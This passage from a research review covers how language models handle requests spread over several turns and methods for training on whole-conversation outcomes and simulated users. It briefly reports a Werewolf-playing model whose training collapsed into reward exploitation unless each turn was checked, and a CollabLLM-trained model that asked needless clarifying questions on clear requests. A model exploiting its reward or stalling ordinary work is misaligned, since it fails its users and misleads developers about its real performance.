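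The software around a model can add to the problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that search a collection of documents and then answer from what they find. Splitting the question across messages reduced answer quality by 11.7 percent when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest one. For some search systems, much of the loss came from rewording the question as clues, even within a single turn. For others, the search found the right evidence over several turns but the model failed to combine it. Repeating earlier information almost closed the gap for some systems.

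Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the difficulty is working out what the user means. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and just supplies the next piece, which a model may treat as confirmation. A person who knew about the melting and heard "three hours" would probably say "no, you've forgotten something" instead of just adding another fact.

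In tests, GPT-5.2's score fell from 94.5 to 69.6 percent on maths problems when they were split across several messages, and from 90.2 to 35.6 percent on calls to software tools. Systems that summarise the conversation or store facts from it raised GPT-4o-mini's average only slightly, from 53.6 percent to 54.7 and 56.5 percent. A separate model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9 percent. That model followed rules drawn from earlier failures, such as using only what the user had said and ignoring the assistant's replies.

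Liu and colleagues also argue that better models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer the user's intent. This doesn't fit the split tests, where the user has supplied every piece by the end. The rewriting model's success also shows that the conversation usually contains enough to reconstruct the request. Liu and colleagues' point about the silent user is more convincing, so the tests may overstate how often assistants would fail with people who correct them. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than the tests, because real users also misunderstand terms, give up, or never provide all the details.

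### Requests that change

People also change their minds. Tack and colleagues built conversations by starting from an ordinary test question and working backwards. They might invent an earlier version of a detail, so that the user first asks for a restaurant in New York and then switches to Brooklyn. They might also invent an earlier task, such as finding a restaurant before booking it. Each conversation ends with the original question, so they could check the result against the original answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.5 when each type of change happened twice.

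| What the user does | School maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for everything at once | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Adds details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Corrects details | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points in maths when details were added, far less than GPT-5.2 lost in Liu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different conversations as well as different models. Tack and colleagues' requests came in fewer pieces, and their simulated user introduced a new detail with words such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". If silence misleads models, a phrase like this should help, though nobody compared requests with and without it. The 19-point loss in document search shows that gradual requests can still cause serious problems. The software results are less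 certain because they come from only 50 problems. Three other models scored zero on these when all three changes occurred, and at least one of them, GPT-5.1, often used up its permitted tool calls.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations. It was right 98 percent of the time after the user added two details, 96 percent after two corrections and 82 percent after two changes of task. Misreading the request therefore seems to matter most when the task changes, but other problems contribute even then. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 an accurate statement of the current request at every turn, its score on database queries after a change of task rose from 65 to 75 percent but stayed below the 80 percent it scored when the request came in a single message.

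Programming conversations add another difficulty, because new code has to keep the old features working. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, had six models write functions and then make seven changes to each. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of the functions lost behaviour that had worked earlier. The usual cause was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement, which is different from forgetting it. Running the original tests after each change, and letting the model retry from the last working version if any test failed, raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent.

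### Training a model to match its own one-message answers

A model that solves the complete problem can provide the example for its own training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, do this in four steps:

1. They collect split conversations on which the model does worse than it does with the complete request.
2. They keep the conversation up to the last user message fixed and have the model write several final replies.
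3. They give each reply a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, plus a small bonus. The bonus is larger if the original model would have been likely to write the same reply after seeing the complete request in one message.
4. They train the model to make the replies with above-average rewards more probable.

The bonus is an average probability per token, divided by the number of replies. With eight replies it can be at most 0.125, so a wrong reply can never earn more than a correct one. The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones: imitating the model's own correct one-message answers, and rewarding correctness alone. The table shows the percentage of split maths problems solved.

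| Model | Before | Imitation | Reward for correctness | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 74.0 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 90.3 |

All four models also improved at split programming tasks, although they had trained only on maths. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 37.0 to 55.2 percent. On problems where the user corrected earlier details, the method improved every model, while imitation made three of the four worse. Training with the bonus alone worked about as well as the full method, which matters because some requests have no checkable answer. However, a model can only learn to match what it already does with a complete request, and the method doesn't teach it to ask for anything.

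Chen and colleagues attribute the original failures to "contextual inertia", a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound. GPT-4o, used as a judge, traced 70 to 90 percent of the failures to earlier replies. Li and colleagues, however, found that blanking out such replies recovers only a seventh of the loss. The judge's figure may be too high, because a judge can find a mistake in an earlier reply even if the model would have failed without it. Blanking out all the replies also discards useful work, which could hide some of the benefit. The true share therefore probably lies between the two figures and varies with the task.

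*Same Evidence, Different Answers* trains a model so that its final reply to a request given in pieces matches its reply to the same request given all at once. *MAIGO* (2026) also trains the replies in between, so that the model makes fewer mistakes along the way.

### Is a short training horizon to blame?

The early answers are the best evidence against one-turn training. When replies are scored one at a time, a confident estimate of Jay's time can score higher than a request for more facts, just as a guess at a laptop repair can. Liu and colleagues also see early answers as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion, though they did not test this by changing the training.

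One training method discourages early answers by rewarding a model for holding back when it lacks information. Chen and colleagues compared its published results for Qwen2.5-7B with their own, which came from training the model to write a better final reply. Before either kind of training, the model kept 55 percent of its one-message performance when requests were split. The first method raised this to 76 percent and the second to 74 percent. Discouraging early answers and teaching a model to recover from them therefore both help.

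The second result is evidence against the horizon being the only cause, because Chen and colleagues' method scores and trains only the last reply, with no credit for anything that happens later. The method adds practice on conversations that contain split requests and the model's own mistakes. Even plain imitation helped on split maths problems when the training included such conversations. Lack of practice with them may therefore explain much of the loss, which also fits the trouble models have in combining separate messages.

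Training for a longer horizon doesn't always improve results, either. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama model trained with CollabLLM, a method that rewards replies for their effect on later turns. It solved 43.3 percent of maths problems given in pieces, compared with 44.3 percent for the ordinary model and 65.4 percent for one trained with their own method. That last model had some advantage because it had been trained on the same kind of split maths problems.

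## How can a model be trained on the outcome of a whole conversation?

The smallest change to ordinary training is to have the model imitate only conversations that went well. A larger change is to have the model hold new conversations, then make its replies more or less probable depending on how those conversations ended. Both approaches judge the conversation as a whole but adjust individual replies, so the developer needs some way to decide how much each reply contributed to the outcome.

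### Imitating what worked

Filtered imitation throws away the unsuccessful conversations and trains on the rest in the usual way. Outcome-conditioned imitation keeps them all but adds a label with the result, so that the model learns how people talk in conversations that succeed and in conversations that fail. In use, the developer sets the label to "success". If the outcome is simply success or failure and the model fits the data perfectly, both methods lead to the same probabilities, which Bayes' rule gives:

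p(reply | history, success) = p(reply | history) × p(success | history, reply) ÷ p(success | history)

Suppose technicians ask what happened in 20 percent of conversations and guess at a remedy in the other 80 percent. As in the earlier laptop example, asking leads to a repair 80 percent of the time and guessing 30 percent. Out of 100 conversations, 16 succeed after a question and 24 after a guess. A model trained to imitate these 40 successful conversations will ask 40 percent of the time and succeed 50 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), compared with 40 percent for the technicians.

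The model still guesses more often than it asks, because many guesses happened to work. If it then holds its own conversations and is trained to imitate the successful ones, it will ask 64 percent of the time, and 83 percent after another round. Liao, Tomlin and Klein used this repeated process to train models to divide books, hats and balls. But filtering doesn't help with hidden knowledge. If a technician based successful advice on an error log that isn't in the transcript, the conversation passes the filter and the model learns to give the same advice without the log.

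### Learning from recordings what each choice is worth

Filtering can also miss a good move that people usually followed up badly. Suppose that guessing at a remedy succeeds 40 percent of the time. After asking a question, a quarter of technicians use the answer well and succeed 90 percent of the time, while the rest use it badly and succeed 10 percent of the time. On average, asking succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so filtering makes asking rarer. But a model that asks and then copies the better technicians would succeed 90 percent of the time.

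Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, designed a method for finding such combinations in recorded conversations. This is ILQL, one of the methods in Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of dialogue games. It trains a network to estimate two quantities for every point in a conversation. Q is the future reward to expect after choosing a particular next word, and V is the value of the conversation so far if the speaker chooses well from there. Each is defined in terms of the other:

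- Q is the immediate reward plus the (discounted) value V of the conversation after the chosen word.
- V is a weighted average of the Q values of the words people actually chose, with extra weight on the high ones.

A setting τ, between 0.5 and 1, controls the extra weight. At 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best choice in the recordings. In the example, guessing is worth 0.4, while the value of having asked is 0.3 when τ is 0.5 and 0.7 when τ is 0.9. Q is still an ordinary average over what users said next, so the method favours the speaker's best choices without assuming that users will respond in the most convenient way.

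ILQL leaves the imitation-trained model as it is and adjusts its word probabilities during a conversation:

adjusted score = log p(word | history) + β (Q − V)

A word becomes more probable if its Q is higher than the value of the conversation so far, and β controls the size of this effect. Estimates for words that never occurred in a similar position are unreliable, so Snell and colleagues added a training term that lowers them. The method is therefore limited to recombining moves that people made.

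The researchers report that ILQL trained on both toxic and non-toxic online comments produced fewer toxic comments than ordinary training on non-toxic comments alone. Examples of failure can evidently be useful when they are labelled as failures. The advantage of combining moves is less certain in conversation, since ILQL scored lower than the simpler Monte Carlo method in all three of Abdulhai and colleagues' dialogue tasks.

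### Crediting replies in new conversations

To discover moves that nobody recorded, a model has to hold new conversations. The standard way of learning from them is the policy gradient. After each conversation, training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

Σ (Rₜ − b) × ∇ log p(reply t | history)

The gradient ∇ log p is the direction that makes a reply more probable. Ordinary imitation follows it for every recorded reply, but here the replies are the model's own, and each is weighted by Rₜ − b. Rₜ is the total reward from turn t onwards, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds 60 percent of the time, every reply in a successful conversation gets a weight of 0.4 and every reply in a failed one gets −0.6. Without the baseline, the weights would be 1 and 0, so the model would imitate only its own successful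 conversations.

This formula gives the same credit to every reply in a conversation that is rewarded only at the end. If a technician makes nine sensible suggestions and one foolish one, and the laptop works in the end, the foolish one becomes more probable too. The error averages out over many conversations, because foolish replies appear more often in failed ones, but this can be slow. If one reply raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, it takes about 200 conversations with the reply and 200 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. The difficulty of working out which replies contributed to the outcome is called the credit assignment problem, and most of the methods below try to reduce it.

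### Two chatbots talking to each other

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, applied the policy gradient to open conversation, where there is no laptop to repair. (The lead author is the Li who had studied generic replies.) They had two copies of a network trained on film subtitles talk to each other, and scored each reply on three qualities:

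- **Ease of answering (weight 0.25).** The researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". A reply scored higher if an ordinary likelihood-trained model gave these responses a low probability as the next turn.
- **New information (0.25).** A reply scored lower the more its internal representation resembled that of the same speaker's previous turn.
- **Coherence (0.5).** This was a form of the mutual information score from the earlier work on generic replies.

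Half of the reward therefore still came from how well a reply fitted the conversation, as scored by models trained on likelihood. The new step was to credit each reply with the total reward for the whole simulated conversation, so a reply could gain from improving the turns after it. These conversations were two turns long at the start of training and grew to at most five, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length.

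The researchers then measured how long two copies of each model talked before one gave a dull response or nearly repeated itself. Conversations averaged 2.68 turns with the ordinary model, 3.40 with the mutual information model and 4.48 with the reward-trained model. The reward penalised both faults that ended a conversation, so this improvement mainly shows that the training worked as designed.

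Human judges compared the reward-trained model with the mutual information model, which makes the results more informative.

| What the judges compared | Reward-trained model preferred | Mutual information model preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply was easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

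Rating replies one at a time would have shown almost no benefit from the training. For instance, when asked "How old are you?", the mutual information model answered "I'm 16" and the reward-trained model answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?". The second is hardly a better answer, but it gives the other speaker something to respond to. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because the reward-trained model also had new rewards. Measuring that would have required a version trained on the same three rewards one reply at a time.

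Some loops also remained. In one simulated conversation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "twelve". The penalty for repetition compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it didn't catch a speaker alternating between two questions, and the network's input was limited to the previous two turns. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

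### Comparing finished conversations

People usually find it easier to say which of two conversations went better than to write a formula for a good one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) extends preference training from single replies to finished conversations. They argue that comparing single replies can be misleading, because when a reply asks for details, raters judge it before the user has answered. A seller's high opening price can also look like a mistake until the sale is complete.

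In the main test, one model played a teacher explaining a topic, and another played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher didn't know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra compared pairs of finished lessons.

The researchers used these comparisons in two ways. One method trained a reward model to score each finished conversation, as InstructGPT's reward model scored single replies, and then trained the teacher to raise that score. The other, MTPO, used no scores. It trained the teacher to produce lessons likely to be preferred to its current ones, so the standard rose as the teacher improved. Both methods penalised drift from the imitation-trained teacher.

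The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred each method's lessons to a rival method's. The MTPO figures are for the better variant of MTPO.

| Size of teacher | Method | Against imitation | Against one-turn reward | Against whole-conversation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | Whole-conversation reward | 84% | 55% | – |
| 770 million parameters | MTPO | 91% | 72% | 71% |
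| 3 billion parameters | Whole-conversation reward | 90% | 82% | – |
| 3 billion parameters | MTPO | 96% | 95% | 86% |

Comparing one-turn reward with whole-conversation reward is the fairest test of whether the longer horizon helps, because both methods use a reward model. Whole-conversation reward won only 55 percent of the time with the smaller teacher model but 82 percent with the larger one. MTPO's larger margins are partly due to the different way it uses preferences. All these figures measure agreement with the model that supplied the training preferences, and none of the lessons had a human student.

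For another baseline, the researchers took each pair of single replies, continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and labelled the replies by which lesson turned out better. Training on these labels unexpectedly did no better than training on ordinary one-turn labels, winning 48.5 percent of the time with a smaller model as the judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that these labels go out of date because they are based on how the original teacher continues the lesson, and the teacher changes during training.

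### Two continuations of the same conversation

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, also compare two continuations but generate new ones as the model changes. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different replies at that turn, y and y′, and continues each conversation to the end.
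3. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
4. Training adjusts the model so that the probability of y, relative to y′, changes in line with the difference between the scores.

The two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so nothing said earlier can explain the difference. Chance still can, because the user may respond differently, but on average the difference equals the difference in value between the two replies. The target for the adjustment is

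log [π(y) ÷ π_old(y)] − log [π(y′) ÷ π_old(y′)] = η (r − r′)

where π_old is the model before the update, r and r′ are the two scores, and η controls the size of the step. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 and η is 1, the odds of y against y′ should rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Two replies that were equally likely would then have relative probabilities of 62 and 38 percent.

The experiments separate two factors that earlier comparisons had mixed together. The first is whether the model is trained on the final result of replies throughout the conversation or only to improve the last reply. The second is whether the earlier turns come from previously recorded conversations or from the current model's own conversations. All four versions use the same kind of update. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged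 over five turns.

| | Training only the last reply | Training replies at any turn on the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns from recordings | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Earlier turns from the model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change added two or three points, so the longer horizon helped about as much as practice on the model's own conversations. With 500 test conversations, gaps this small could partly be due to chance. In a second test, where the user's questions were fixed in advance, REFUEL again did best. But a model trained on replies at every turn of recorded histories scored 34 percent on one of the two datasets, compared with 70 percent for a model trained only on the last reply. A longer horizon can therefore do harm when the histories don't come from the model itself.

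Gao and colleagues emphasise that their model beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations. Their model did better at turns 4 and 5, winning 57.2 and 58.6 percent of comparisons with the original model, while Llama-3.1-70B won 53.0 and 55.4 percent. Over all five turns, however, Llama-3.1-70B won 61.2 percent and their model won 56.6 percent.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows it

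CollabLLM applies the same idea to the assistant's habit of answering before it knows what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to:

MR(reply | history, goal) = average of R*(history + reply + future turns | goal)

MR stands for multiturn-aware reward, and the average is over the ways the conversation might continue. R* is a score for the resulting conversation, which adds up three parts:

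- **Success.** The final answer or document is compared with a reference, such as the correct solution to a maths problem.
- **Length.** Every token the user has to read or write subtracts a little, up to a total of 1. In the maths and programming tasks, the penalty reaches this limit at 2,000 tokens.
- **Interactivity.** A language model rates how engaged the assistant is and how well it finds out what the user needs, from 0 to 1.

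Averaging over every possible future of a conversation is impossible, so the researchers simulate three for each reply, extending at most two turns ahead. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal but has instructions to be vague at first.

Suppose a user asks for "a short report on the project". The assistant could write it immediately or first ask who will read it. In three simulated futures, writing immediately leads to scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, because the report matches what the user wanted in only one of them. Asking first leads to scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9.

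| Reply | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Multiturn-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarifying question | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Training would therefore favour the question. Sampling several futures for each reply matters because, with only one, the direct answer would score higher than the question in two of the nine possible pairings and tie with it in another.

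This pattern appeared in a real case from the programming task, where a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another asked about the user's preferences first. The code was rated higher for immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero when checked for a correct solution, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored clearly higher on the multiturn-aware reward.

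### What did CollabLLM achieve?

Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the multiturn-aware reward ranked them. The first version learned to imitate the best-ranked replies, a kind of filtered imitation. Further versions used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one. The final version used "online DPO", in which the pairs came from the model's own replies.

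The main baseline was the same Llama model, prompted at length to ask clarifying questions, keep the long-term goal in mind and avoid wasting the user's time. The document scores are BLEU scores against a target article.

| Version | Documents | Programs that passed their tests | Maths problems solved | Interactivity (documents / programs / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 / 22 / 44 |
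| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Imitating the best-ranked replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 / 42 / 58 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The researchers summarise these results as average relative gains over the best baseline of 18.5 percent in task performance and 46.3 percent in interactivity. In maths, the relative gain of 32 percent means that the share of problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent, or eight more of the 200 problems. Interactivity rose much more, but it was part of the reward. Conversations also became shorter. The assistant wrote about 2,370 tokens per maths conversation, compared with 2,900 for the prompted version.

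The best evidence that simulating future turns helped comes from the document task, where the researchers also trained a version with the same kinds of reward but no simulated turns. It did worse on document quality, length and interactivity than versions trained with one to three simulated turns. The researchers chose two turns as a compromise between results and cost.

Training made the model better at recognising ambiguity, but it also led the model to ask many more unnecessary questions. After training the model on programming, Wu and colleagues tested it on questions about short passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent for the original Llama, and on 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 percentage points.

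The researchers also ran a study with 201 paid participants. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns, without knowing which assistant it was. Satisfaction, rated from 1 to 10, was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original Llama, and participants spent 10.4 percent less time. They rated the finished document very good in 56.9 percent of cases with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3 percent with the original. Participants took longer with the prompted assistant than with the original, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Another participant had to repeat information to CollabLLM as well.

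This study is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people judged the results of their own conversations. But it doesn't show how much the longer horizon contributed. CollabLLM had also learned from replies by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and no participant used a version trained on one-turn rewards. The benefit also depends on the conversation. CollabLLM didn't help in Chen and colleagues' test on maths problems given in pieces, perhaps because the simulated user supplied the next piece whether or not the assistant asked for it.

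### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

A narrower method is to continue the conversation for only one more exchange before choosing the better reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) use this method in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* because they also suspect that one-turn ratings discourage clarifying questions.

The training data consisted of short factual questions that several people had answered, often with different interpretations in mind. Suppose five people ask which country won the football championship, and three mean the men's tournament and two the women's. A direct answer about the men's tournament satisfies three of them and scores 0.6. If the model asks which tournament they mean, five simulated users reply and the model answers each of them. If four of those answers are right, the clarifying question scores 0.8 and becomes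 the preferred reply in training. If the user's question is clear, both replies might score 1.0. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

The labels depend on whether an answer matches the one a person gave, so no model has to judge quality or engagement. But the method works only where the possible answers are known, and it doesn't reward anything beyond a single clarification. CollabLLM can cover open-ended tasks such as writing an article, but it has to discourage needless questions indirectly, through its penalty on length.

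Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Labelling by the later answer improved F1 by 4 to 5 percent compared with training on one-turn preferences. F1 combines how many of the expected answers a model gives with how many of its answers are right. A version that could choose between asking and answering was 3 percent more accurate in judging when to ask. These gains are modest, but they can be attributed fairly directly to the extra exchange, because both kinds of training used preferences over the same sorts of reply.

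### Credit for each turn

In longer conversations, even a good estimate of the final result gives little guidance about individual turns. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in emotional support, where conversations can last up to 30 turns. A judge model tracks three needs of a simulated user: to be understood, to be comforted and to be helped forward. These needs are the coordinates of a point, and the origin represents a user whose needs have been met. The reward for a reply is how much closer it moves the point to the origin.

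Suppose the distance is 10 at the start, and 7, 8 and 3 after the next three replies. The rewards are 3, −1 and 5. The second reply increased the distance slightly, perhaps by raising a painful subject, but it may have made the third reply possible. Without discounting, the rewards from each reply onwards add up to 7, 4 and 5.

| Reply | Distance afterwards | Immediate reward | Reward from here onwards |
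|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Training only on immediate rewards would penalize the second reply for its short-term effect, while training only on totals would credit it with progress that may have been entirely due to the third. MICA weights the two equally after putting them on a common scale. It compares a reply's total with the totals at the same turn in a group of conversations from the same starting point, and its immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in that group.

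The table compares MICA with GRPO, a widely used method that gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, based on how the conversation scored relative to others in its group. GRPO received the same rewards as MICA, summed into one number. The scores come from EMPA, a test of emotional support, and are averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | Same credit for every turn (GRPO) | Credit by turn (MICA) |
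|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Dividing the credit between turns helped all four models, and for three of them it added more than whole-conversation reward had added to the untrained model. This suggests that some weak results from whole-conversation training come from how it spreads credit, not from the outcome being a poor goal. However, MICA needs a judge that can score every turn, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to obtain in many real settings. Training also used a version of the test environment, although with different judge and user models. Qwen3-32B improved by less than two points on two tests of emotional understanding that didn't involve long conversations.

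### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea of a model talking to itself, but with more participants and a definite outcome. In its method, OMAR, a single model plays every participant in a conversation, and each participant has a different role and goal. When the conversation ends, each participant receives its own reward. Training divides this reward first among the participant's turns, then among the words in each turn. The researchers found that treating a long conversation as a single sequence of words made the credit too erratic.

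One test used the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. Each player on the winning team received a reward of 1 and each player on the losing team received 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55 to 72 percent.

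The researchers also describe tactics such as hiding one's identity, which appeared in 59 percent of interactions by werewolves who survived to the end and 35 percent of interactions by those who were eliminated. Concealment is therefore correlated with survival, but showing that training produced the concealment would require comparing its rates before and after training.

In a second environment, pairs of characters, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over apples, pursued conflicting goals. Jiang and colleagues report that the trained model did better than both the original model and a version that other researchers had trained with a reward for each utterance. The largest gain was in seeking compromise, which was not one of the listed reward criteria. However, GPT-5 supplied both the rewards and the final ratings, and may have favoured compromise in both.

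It was still hard to assign credit to individual replies, because one team always wins in Werewolf and so some poor replies are rewarded in every game. The researchers started from a model trained on games between human experts. They used GPT-5 to check every turn and withheld the reward from any that was unnatural, showed no reasoning or copied the game's instructions. They also stopped training early if too many turns failed the check. Without these measures, training easily failed because the model exploited the reward.

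## Who plays the other speaker, and who judges the result, during training?

Other language models usually fill both roles. One writes the user's messages while the assistant trains, and another scores the finished conversations. Logs of past conversations can't replace the simulated user because, as *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out, they don't show how a user would have responded to a question the assistant never asked.

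Errors in either model can change what the assistant learns. In the earlier laptop example, asking what happened led to a repair 80 percent of the time and guessing 30 percent. If only 30 percent of real users answer the question and the rest leave, asking succeeds just 24 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.8), so guessing is better. But an assistant that trains with a simulated user who always answers will still learn to ask. A poor judge can teach the assistant to guess when asking works better. If the judge counts 90 percent of confident guesses as repairs and scores the other conversations correctly, guessing scores 0.9 and asking scores 0.8 when every user answers.

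### Assistants in the role of users

The simulated user is usually an ordinary assistant instructed to act like a person who wants something. Naous, Laban and colleagues argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) that this is a poor choice because developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and cooperative, which real users often aren't.

UserLM-8b is a next-utterance predictor trained to play the user. Its training data came from about 344,000 English conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each user wanted, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict each user message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict where the user ended the conversation.

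| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (out of 100) | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Words shared with the summary of the user's aim | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the role of user | 39% | 94% | – |
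| Keeping to the original aim | 71% | 95% | – |

In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role twice as often, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

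The choice of simulator also affected the same assistant's score. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent on maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But UserLM-8b revealed less of the necessary information (about 76 percent, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o) and far more often added demands of its own, so part of the drop may come from incomplete or harder tasks. The researchers did not have people attempt the same tasks, so we can't tell which score is closer to what real users would get.

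Other tests of realism also disagree. In a small blind test of *PersonaForge* (2026), a system for simulating users, annotators correctly identified transcripts as real or simulated 51.6 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But a transcript can look human even if the simulated user doesn't react as a person would. *UXBench Pro* (2026) therefore measures wording and behaviour separately, by having a simulator take over 150 real sessions partway through and comparing its messages and feedback with the real user's. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that simulated users tended to leave out the friction that people introduce, which could make assistants look better than they are.

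### What an assistant learns from its partner

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user to measure its effect on the trained assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in conversations of up to five exchanges with one of four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were prompted to play the user, and the fourth was trained on real user messages from WildChat. Two judge models, which had access to the user's goal, scored each finished conversation.

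The first two columns of scores show how well each assistant did after training, out of 100, with two of these simulated users. The last two show how often judges preferred it to the original assistant, first on WildBench, a test built from real requests, then in a study with people.

| Partner during training | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the trained user model | Preferred on WildBench | Preferred by people |
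|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% | – |
| Role-player with varied personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% | – |
| Trained user model | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that partner by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-player's predictable replies. The user's replies determine which situation the assistant faces next, so a predictable user lets it practise on only a narrow range of conversations. Replacing the role-player with a larger model made no significant difference, but enlarging the trained user model from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate on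 WildBench from 67.9 to 75.0 percent.

WildBench may favour the trained user model, because its requests come from the same source as that model's training data. The study with people avoids this problem. Its 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. But they judged only single replies, and the study covered only writing. On WildBench, the choice of partner made no significant difference in maths or programming.

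Training with a prompted partner can work. CollabLLM was trained this way and satisfied real users better than the original model did, even though the real users' messages were shorter, less predictable and more emotional than the simulated ones. *UserRL* (2025) likewise reports that assistants trained with simulated users did well with other simulators and, in some evaluations, with real people.

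### Rewarding a model for sounding like a person

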